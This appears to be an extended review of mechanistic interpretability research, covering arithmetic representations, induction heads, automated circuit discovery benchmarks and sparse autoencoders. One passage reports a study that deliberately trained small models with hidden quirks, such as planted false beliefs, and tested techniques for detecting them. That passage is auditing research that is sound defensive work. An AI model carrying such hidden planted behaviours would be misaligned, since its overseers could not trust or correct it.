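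The depth matches layer 18 in Feucht and colleagues' work, but the pattern looks more like arithmetic modulo 12, with answers arranged by month as soon as they appear. The two findings may be compatible. Arora and colleagues studied a different question and analysed representations rather than neurons, so they did not establish whether the model first computes a base-10 sum.

A circle can appear in a model's activations even if the model barely uses it. The gap between the second and third months, which the task doesn't require, formed just as neat a circle, but removing it made almost no difference. The circle could have arisen simply because the month names appeared together in the prompt.

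In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) systematically tested this worry on the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. For each quantity in addition and multiplication, they checked whether a probe can read it from the activations, whether its values form a recognisable shape, whether that shape belongs to the quantity itself or to a related one, and whether changing the shape changes the model's output.

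In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit may be detecting the 21 instead. When Kumar and colleagues removed the directions for such related quantities, the evidence for the shape grew stronger in 19% of the 1,330 cases they could judge. Only 46 cases passed all four tests.

That count exaggerates the problem. The thresholds are strict, and a quantity that depends entirely on another can be expected to fail the third test even if the model uses it. Shapes that failed the third test affected the output about as often as those that passed. Where the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was either a close relative of the helix or a torus. The study supports the helix as a description of how these models store numbers, but it also shows that a successful probe establishes little about which quantity a model is computing with.

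*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a particularly clear gap between storing numbers and adding them in a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained further on arithmetic. At the position of the answer, a probe could read the last digits of both inputs but found hardly any trace of the last digit of their sum.

Llama-3.1-8B may represent the weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a circle, rather than as points on a continuous scale. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations steadily round the circle in an early layer. The model's behaviour changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. They also tested whether positions between two days represent the time of day. Adding a clock time to a prompt shifted the day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring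 days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and moving activations along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

This doesn't conflict with the algorithms from small networks, which only need a fixed set of points, but it does mean that researchers cannot assume the model can use every position on a circle. Fuentes and colleagues likewise found that the formula for the modulo 113 network fits less well around the points the network needs than at them.

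### Induction heads

The most successful case of transfer outside arithmetic is the induction head, which continues repeated text with the help of a head in an earlier layer. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace", the earlier head records at "Lovelace" that the previous token was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the induction head searches for that record and predicts "Lovelace". A single layer of attention cannot easily do both steps.

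In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads explain much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. It improved abruptly early in training, when induction heads formed. They showed by ablation that the heads were responsible in small models, but their evidence for large models was mainly that the two changes coincided.

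In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disputed how far induction heads explain in-context learning in large models. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples, such as naming a country's capital. When they ablated each kind in 12 language models, they found that accuracy on tasks taught by a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

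The two studies partly measured different things. A model can predict late tokens better by copying names and phrases that recur, which induction heads do well, but inferring a task from examples takes more than copying. Induction heads therefore generalised from two-layer networks to large models, but the broader theory that they account for in-context learning generalised less well. The change during training also shows that a component found in a small network may be an early stage of something a larger model later develops.

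Within one family of language models, circuits seem fairly stable as training continues and models grow. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) analysed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, over 300 billion tokens of training. In most of them, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Trott found that heads that attend to the previous token appear at about the same point.

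Individual heads changed function during training. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held steady. To test whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each of its steps contributed to naming the recipient in sentences about two people, the task for which GPT-2 Small has a known circuit. The contributions stayed stable through training, and the larger models used broadly the same steps, though the 160-million-weight model lacked one type of head that the others had.

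This is good evidence that a circuit's functional description can stay accurate even when different heads implement it. It is weaker evidence about known algorithmic tasks, because even the smallest Pythia is a language model trained on the same text as the largest. The tasks tested on Pythia were also simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues think the trends could well differ on harder tasks with more possible solutions.

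### Gradient descent inside the prompt

A bolder theory of in-context learning came from a known algorithmic task. Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on prompts that list input-output pairs from a random linear rule, followed by a new input. Each prompt used a new rule, yet the networks predicted the output for the new input about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method.

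In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues proposed an explanation. Suppose the rule is y = wx and a learner starts with w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

An attention head without its usual nonlinear step, the softmax, can compute this prediction exactly. It compares the new input with each earlier one, which gives xᵢ · x, and uses the results to weight the outputs yᵢ. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, the prediction for x = 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which matches the rule y = 2x. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer by hand and found that trained one-layer networks behaved almost identically to it.

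Even on this task, the explanation does not fit every network. Fu and colleagues (2023) argued that deeper transformers find the rule faster than gradient descent could and more closely resemble Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error.

The evidence from language models is weaker still. Dai and colleagues (2022) reported that examples in a prompt change a GPT model's activations and attention much as training on those examples does. But Deutch and colleagues (2023) found that untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt, reached comparable similarity scores. These scores therefore could not show that language models run gradient descent internally.

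Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared the two processes in LLaMA-7B, an earlier model in the Llama family, and found that they changed its predictions differently and were not equally sensitive to the order of the examples. Order makes no difference in the formula above, because a sum is the same in any order, but rearranging the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer considerably. This rules out the simplest version of the theory for LLaMA-7B, though a model could still use some other learning procedure that depends on order. The regression networks were trained only on prompts that followed a hidden linear rule, which are very rare in a language model's training text.

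## Do circuit-finding methods tested on known tasks work on language models?

The search for the adding neurons in Llama-3.1-8B showed that a method can carry over even when the mechanism it first revealed does not. But people had to decide where to look, and a language model has too many components to check by hand. Researchers have therefore automated part of such searches, and they can test the resulting programs on networks whose mechanism is known.

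### How a program finds a circuit

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) turned patching into an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher first picks a behaviour and some prompts that show it. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The researcher also needs corrupted prompts that lack the cue, such as sentences in which the first year ends in 01.

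The program treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge is a connection from one node's output to a later node's input. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, doing the same thing at every edge:

1. Overwrite what the edge carries with what it carries on a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much further this moves the network's answer probabilities from those of the intact network.
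3. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the edge overwritten for good. Otherwise restore it.

The edges ACDC keeps form the circuit. On the sentences about wars, it kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the circuit those researchers found.

This takes at least one run of the network per edge, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching is a faster method that estimates all the effects from a few runs. Training already computes gradients, which give the rate at which an output changes when an activation changes slightly. If m is the score the researcher cares about and a is an activation, then

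effect of patching ≈ (corrupted a − original a) × (rate of change of m with a)

The estimate is exact if m changes linearly, but networks are highly nonlinear. Suppose m = ReLU(a), the original a is −1 and the corrupted a is 3. Patching raises m from 0 to 3. But the rate of change at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero and the edge appears to have no effect. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the rate over several points between the two values. With five evenly spaced points, four of the five rates are 1, and the estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, close to the true change of 3.

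Conmy and colleagues judged their algorithms mainly against circuits that people had worked out in language models, but they thought these circuits probably include some irrelevant edges and miss some important ones. One such circuit, for naming the recipient in a sentence about two people (the "name task" below), has 1,041 edges. ACDC also tended to miss heads that work against the right answer, and its results depended heavily on the choice of score and corrupted prompts, so when an algorithm and a hand-made circuit disagree, either could be wrong.

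### Networks built around a known circuit

Researchers can avoid this problem by building the circuit themselves, for example with Tracr, a compiler from Lindner and colleagues that turns a program into a transformer's weights. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two such networks. ACDC did badly when they overwrote edges with activations from corrupted prompts, but recovered the whole circuit at any threshold when they used zeros instead.

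The success of patching with zeros on Tracr's compiled networks is misleading. Most weights and activations in these networks are already zero, so writing a zero into an unused edge probably changes nothing. Many researchers distrust zeros in trained networks, where a component may never output zero and a zero may affect later components unpredictably. Someone who used Tracr to choose between the two kinds of patching would therefore have picked the one that is less trusted for trained networks.

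Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) give reasons to distrust compiled weights in *INTERPBENCH*. Compiled networks give every variable its own dimensions and use only a small part of their activations, so a researcher who adjusts a method until it works on them may be adjusting it to these oddities. Lindner and colleagues had tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the activations, but components that are entirely zero stay zero.

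InterpBench instead contains 86 networks that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow a given circuit. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The last follows a simplified version of GPT-2 Small's circuit for the name task. Before training, the researchers assign each part of the circuit to a component of the new network, such as an attention head in the same layer. Training then penalises three kinds of error:

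- The network gives a wrong answer.
- The researchers patch a component that belongs to the circuit, and the output differs from what the same swap produces in the original program.
- They patch a component outside the circuit, and the output changes.

An earlier training method produced networks that gave the right answers and responded correctly to swaps inside the circuit, but components outside the circuit also affected the output. Adding a penalty for these outside effects largely stopped them.

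The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues plotted an MLP's weights for one task, and the distribution was close to that of a normally trained network, whereas most of the compiled weights were zero. ACDC's behaviour on the new networks was also closer to its behaviour on normally trained ones. However, when the researchers replaced components with zeros, some components outside the circuit mattered. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that replacing components with zeros has a bad reputation as a test.

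They compared five methods on 16 of the networks. Each method gives every edge a score, and they measured how well the scores separated the true circuit from the rest using AUROC, the chance that a random edge from the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5. ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients did best, with no detectable difference between them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which nodes it can switch off. A random ACDC result would be better than a random subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time. Conmy and colleagues, relying mostly on hand-made circuits, had found no clear winner between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

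Plain attribution patching did badly, but this may be because of the networks it was tested on. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap on the validation data gave the right result. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each swap, so very small gradients give it little information. ACDC doesn't have this problem because it makes the swaps and measures their effects directly.

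### Do the rankings agree?

For natural models there is no true circuit to compare with, so *MIB* scores circuits by faithfulness. If m is the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the corrupted prompt, then a circuit C in a network N scores

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the network with everything patched. A circuit that behaves just like the full model scores 1. MIB computes f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and reports the average distance from 1. Lower is better.

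No published study appears to have measured how well a method's rank on known circuits predicts its rank on language models. MIB allows a rough comparison because it also uses one network trained to contain a known circuit for the name task, following InterpBench. The table gives some of MIB's scores on this task.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
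|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| With integrated gradients, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The results in the table partly agree, since integrated gradients did well on the known circuit and on both language models. One version of it was the best method overall across MIB's language models, and Gupta and colleagues had also found it to be among the best.

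Other methods ranked differently on the known circuit and on language models. Exact patching was worse than random on the known circuit but the best method on GPT-2. The information flow routes method, which keeps an edge if one component's output resembles the next one's input, matched a version of integrated gradients on the known circuit but did much worse on the language models. On Llama-3.1 it scored 0.84, worse than random.

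MIB scored ten methods, including variants, on a known circuit and on language models. The methods' rankings on the known circuit and on Qwen-2.5 have a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation is about −0.1 between the known circuit and GPT-2, and only about 0.3 between the two language models, so the known circuit predicted the ranking on Qwen-2.5 better than GPT-2 did. None of these figures is reliable, because they come from ten related methods and a single known circuit, and exact patching alone has a large effect on them.

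Results also differ somewhat between the two sets of known circuits. Plain attribution patching did badly on InterpBench's 16 networks, but on MIB's it did slightly better than one version of integrated gradients. MIB doesn't rank ACDC, one of the two best methods on InterpBench.

Exact patching may have done badly partly because the *MIB* team had to run it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge with all the others intact. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, overwriting just one has no effect, so both look useless. ACDC would remove one and then keep the other, because removing both would change the output.

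Methods designed for MIB's language models have since improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which entrants did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effect on the model was unstable. Better faithfulness scores are useful but don't show that the winning methods find the true circuits.

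### The choice of test model

A ranking can also depend on how researchers made the test models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this with model organisms. Their results are relevant to any benchmark whose developers train their own test models, although the study did not test circuit-finding methods.

Researchers gave 61 small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried four techniques for discovering the quirk from a model's activations.

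The techniques' success varied greatly between models that behaved alike. No training method consistently made quirks easy to find, and the methods' ranking changed between quirks and sometimes between base models. Models were often harder to interpret when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the data of an ordinary training stage, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so these differences were not just noise.

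Szablewski and colleagues trained another 96 models to imitate the outputs of models that had the quirk. One technique, in which a second language model answers questions about the tested model's activations, identified the quirk 41% of the time in the directly trained models but 16% in their imitators. The researchers suggest that direct training leaves traces of its unnatural data in a model, and that these traces don't pass to imitators.

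They recommend testing each technique on models made in many ways. InterpBench made all its networks the same way, so its 16 results on attribution patching may be closer to one independent result than to 16.

### Many circuits that pass

These benchmarks assume there is one right circuit to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

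Researchers ran every possible subnetwork of a neural network on its own, with the rest deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each one as steps in a formula for XOR. XOR has several formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". A neuron's activations can fit a step in more than one formula, depending on where one draws the line between true and false. On average, each of the 85 circuits had 536 consistent interpretations.

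Starting from the algorithm didn't lead to a single explanation. The researchers took two formulas and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To pass, a group had to respond to swaps between inputs as the formula predicts. Both formulas had groups that passed, with 159 different matches in total.

The totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network, and many of the circuits must overlap heavily. XOR also has only four inputs (apart from some added noise), so there is very little behaviour to test an explanation against. As Casper had warned, a subnetwork that works on its own need not be what the full network uses. But both formulas also passed the tests based on swaps, which are stricter.

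It is unclear whether language models have the problem to the same degree. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several logic tasks at once, the number fell as they added tasks, up to about four. Language models are far wider than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so the two differences could have opposite effects. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed, though the researchers could not search the earlier layers.

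Uniqueness arguably doesn't matter as long as the explanations agree about the cases an engineer cares about. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and predict the same results, and an engineer may need only an explanation that lets them predict and control a model. But two circuits that match on four inputs could respond differently to a fifth kind of input, or to the deletion of a neuron.

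Researchers who want a single explanation need stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. They suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. InterpBench's training does something similar by penalising any effect from outside the circuit.

### Brackets and misleading attention

Researchers can also reach wrong conclusions by examining one component at a time. This is tempting with attention patterns, because they show which earlier tokens a head reads. If a model used the textbook solution for balanced brackets, a head would attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

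In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not show the textbook pattern. They also compared 40 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, by summing the squared differences between their attention patterns on one string. This sum averaged 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the networks received position information, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

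They proved why so many attention patterns work. In ([]{, the pair [] is complete and should not affect what comes next. The network can ignore the pair, as in the textbook solution, or it can read both brackets and let their contributions cancel. Under some assumptions about the first layer, a network needs this cancellation to predict perfectly at any length, and with a suitable design the cancellation is also enough. A head can meet this condition while spreading its attention evenly over all the brackets, in which case we can't learn anything about the task from its attention pattern.

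Another of their theorems shows that, with high probability, a large enough transformer with random weights contains close approximations of any two given smaller transformers, and that deleting weights can expose either one. The deletions can leave any chosen weight matrix identical in both cases, so someone who looked only at that matrix could not tell which of the two functions the network computes. The theorem proves that such networks exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, so the experiments with attention are more informative about trained networks.

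Even there, the variation fell to 0.24 when Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to one simple code for bracket type and depth. The trained networks also did much worse on strings about 16 times longer than those in training, so they had not learned the full rule. Adding a penalty that encouraged cancellation improved their performance on the longer strings.

Wen and colleagues don't think their results contradict circuit-level work, and the results are weaker evidence against ACDC than against reading attention patterns by eye. ACDC judges an edge by how intervening on it changes the output, with the rest of the network in place. A network can still rely on a tidy pattern, as Sharma and colleagues' bracket networks did, but researchers have to intervene to find out.

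### When the translation does the computing

Other methods start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If the researcher finds the part of the activations that stores the carry and replaces the first sum's value with the second's, the model should answer 32 instead of 42 for the first sum. Because the carry may be spread over many neurons, the researcher trains a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back.

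Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map is unrestricted, because under fairly weak assumptions some map will make any network pass as an implementation of any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output can be produced by some activations. Since the activations then identify the input, the map can compute the carry itself, even if the network doesn't, and choose new activations that produce the required answer.

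This also happened in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used flexible maps to reach 100% on the name task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Researchers could avoid this problem by allowing only simple maps, and most already use linear ones, which cannot do such calculations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a variable in a pre-trained large language model that required a non-linear map, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols in a non-linear way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the choice of map a dilemma, because a linear map could miss a real mechanism and a flexible map could produce a false one. They also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed. The map's complexity might therefore be evidence in itself,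 but they know of no principled way to weigh it against accuracy.

Linear maps also turned out to be unreliable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. An added neuron records whether the subject is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

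We can write the activations as two numbers, with the unused gender neuron first and the direction that controls the verb second. A negative second number means "is" and a positive one means "are". If "the man" is (−3, −1) and "the woman" is (3, −1), the model outputs "is" after both. Swapping the diagonal part, halfway between the two axes, from "the woman" into "the man" adds (3, 3) and gives (0, 2), so the model outputs "are". The reverse swap gives (0, −4), which means "is". The test therefore supports the false theory that women take plural verbs, even though the gender neuron does nothing.

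Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features in real language models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Their maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than the rotations usually used.

Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a similar illusion involving normally inactive pathways. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a successful intervention may legitimately use such pathways. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued this partly on the grounds that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model. That reply works for someone who wants to steer a model, but not for someone who wants to know how it works without intervention, when the gender neuron plays no part.

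*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that passing the test also doesn't show which part of the network represents which variable, even if the network and the algorithm agree under every matching intervention. Further checks, such as Feucht and colleagues' swaps between tasks, can help because a direction that works on one task only by accident is less likely to work on another.

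### When failure on an easy case counts

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test. They argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network that performs a single task won't give faithful results on a leading language model. Success on the tiny network is much weaker evidence that a method will work on the larger model, which may be harder to analyse in other ways. Information flow routes, for example, scores respectably on MIB's known circuit but poorly on most of the language models.

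A method that fails on a small network may still work on a language model, because the small network isn't always easier in every respect that matters to the method. Plain attribution patching did badly on InterpBench, yet its circuits for the name task and for arithmetic in Llama-3.1 were almost perfectly faithful, with scores of 0.01. A researcher who had dropped the method after InterpBench would have lost a fast and apparently useful tool. However, nobody knows whether those circuits are the true ones, so the InterpBench failure might still have pointed to a real problem with the method. ACDC's trouble with compiled networks may not carry over to language models either, because it depended on how Conmy and colleagues patched the compiled networks.

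Some methods need conditions that only larger networks provide. For example, Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders because their networks have too few features for the result to be informative. An error in the answer key could also make a good method score poorly.

Failures count most heavily against universal claims, because a counterexample in a network of any size can refute them. The inert gender neuron refutes the claim that any explanation that passes a test based on swaps with linear maps must be right, and the XOR network refutes the claim that only one circuit can pass. These cases don't show how often such a test is wrong on language models, and it could still be right most of the time.

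When a method scores badly on a known task, the reason matters more than the score for judging whether it will also fail on language models. Exact patching misses edges that can substitute for each other, and this weakness probably carries over, because language models also have heads that partly compensate when researchers remove another. The very small gradients that hurt attribution patching may be a by-product of how Gupta and colleagues trained their networks, and anyone who wants to use the method on a language model can measure the model's gradients first.

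## Do feature-finding methods that began with toy models work on language models?

Circuit-finding methods take a network's neurons and attention heads as given and look for the ones that matter. But a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of important neurons may explain little. Researchers also need a way to find the features. Their best-known method, the sparse autoencoder, came from a 2022 toy model. They have since tried it on networks with known features and on large language models.

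### Why features overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions, as directions that partly overlap. This is called superposition. To show that it can happen, they trained small networks on made-up data. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list through a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

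h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term shrinks as the network represents more features. The second grows when two directions overlap, because one active feature then looks like a weak version of another. In a purely linear network, this interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature is worth. A ReLU changes the balance by turning negative interference into zero.

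The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. If only the first is active, with value 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the output is (0.8, 0), which is correct. If only the second is active, with the same value, then h = −0.8 and the output is (0, 0.8), which is also correct. The network makes mistakes only when both features are active and partly cancel. If they are equally important and each is active 10% of the time, the average loss is about 0.003, compared with 0.031 for a network that stores only one feature and always guesses the other's average. If both features are always active, sharing the dimension is worse, with a loss of 0.33 compared with 0.083.

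Trained networks behaved the same way, and they switched sharply between strategies. With five features in two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) has since extended the theory of when such a network represents all features and when it leaves some out.

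Elhage and colleagues suspected that the tidy shapes were partly peculiar to their set-up, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their model shows that a network can benefit from overlapping its features if those features are rare. But the researchers supplied the list of features, so the experiment is no evidence that a language model has such a list.

### From made-up data to a language model

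If features are rare directions that overlap, it may be possible to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector x as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where it learns the directions d and most of the coefficients f are zero. In the original version, the coefficients can't be negative, and training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets how strongly training pushes the coefficients towards zero. Nothing in this formula refers to the true features, so it was not obvious that the learned directions would match them.

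Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested this in late 2022 in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder recovered almost all the features when λ was in the right range, even with a dictionary several times larger than necessary. When λ was too low, it reconstructed the activations well but learned the wrong features. Other researchers repeated the experiment in *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*.

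The Conjecture researchers had no list of a language model's true features to compare with, so they looked for signs that had accompanied success on the artificial data. For example, two dictionaries of different sizes should largely agree if both have found the true features. In a small six-layer language model they often didn't, and the other signs also differed from those seen on the artificial data. The researchers suggested several possible reasons, including that the dictionaries were too small, that the artificial data had too little superposition, and that real activations have no consistent true features. One of them later wrote that the language-model autoencoders had probably not trained for long enough.

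Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that early sparse autoencoders found readable features in small transformers, such as features for DNA sequences and legal terms. Other teams then scaled the method up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

Simple arithmetic already showed that the penalty could cause errors. A commenter on the Conjecture report imagined an autoencoder with one feature that has to reproduce the number 2. If the loss is (2 − f)² + f, it is lowest at f = 1.5, so the penalty makes every coefficient too small. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argues that the penalty also favours common combinations over single features. Suppose two features at right angles are usually active together, each with strength 1. Representing them separately gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, but one direction halfway between them can represent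 both with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Some later autoencoders, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the largest coefficients.

### Boards as an answer key

Board games offer a test closer to language. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two eight-layer transformers trained to predict moves, one on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. Because the moves determine the board, the researchers could check whether an autoencoder had a feature for a specific fact about it, such as a knight on f3.

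They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage finds the feature that best matches each combination of piece and square, then averages how good these matches are. The score is 1 only if every combination has a feature that is active on exactly the boards with that piece on that square. Board reconstruction measures how much of the board can be recovered by combining all the features that are right at least 95% of the time about some piece and square.

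| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The very low scores for random networks show that the autoencoders had picked up something the trained networks had learned. The autoencoders also improved on the earlier one described in *Alternative sparsity methods*, in which only 33 features were a good match for any of the 180 possible combinations of position and state.

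The gap between autoencoders and probes is less encouraging. Probes have the advantage of training on labelled boards, but their near-perfect scores show that the network contained the information, as a direction for each piece and square. Most of these directions had no close match in the autoencoder's dictionary. Knowing the true board also made it possible to see that autoencoders with 8,192 features recovered it better than those with 4,096. The two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures, which are the number of active features and how well the network still predicts when it runs on the reconstruction.

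Karvonen and colleagues had to decide which properties count as features, so a network could score lower for representing the board in some other sensible way. They found, as Nanda had, that features usually depended on whose turn it was, so they used only positions where White was about to move.

### Harder artificial data

The Conjecture test was easy in one important respect, because it had only two features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues used 32, which is closer to the ratio in the autoencoders that people train on language models. They gave four modern types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only 3 of 3,200. The fourth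 type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

When some features were much rarer than others, as they seem to be in language models, all four methods explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. If the rare features of a language model are the ones that matter for safety, missing them is a serious weakness.

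*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Each learned feature is scored on how accurately it detects its closest true feature. The best autoencoder scored about 0.88, while probes trained with labels scored 0.97. Every true feature in the benchmark is a direction, which is the assumption behind autoencoders, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the failures to the autoencoders rather than the assumption. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test because a method that fails when its assumption holds is unlikely to work on a language model.

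The best autoencoder differs between the two sets of artificial data. The Matryoshka type, which must reconstruct activations from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole, came first on *SynthSAEBench* but was one of the three types that recovered few features in Korznikov and colleagues' tests. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Korznikov and colleagues counted how many of all the true features had a match, whereas *SynthSAEBench* credits a small dictionary for detecting the features it does learn. A developer who used only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong design for a language model.

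### Results on language models

Autoencoders have often done worse than simpler methods on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which ordinary probes detected concepts better than autoencoder features did. The evidence on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, is in dispute. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page of song lyrics and notes about interpretability, lists a paper called *AxBench*, according to whose title even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, and a reply whose title says the opposite. (The weak results also contributed to Google DeepMind's turn away from full reverse-engineering.)

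Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders have to learn the right features to do well on the standard scores. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts either fixed at random values or kept close to them. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on automated ratings of feature interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

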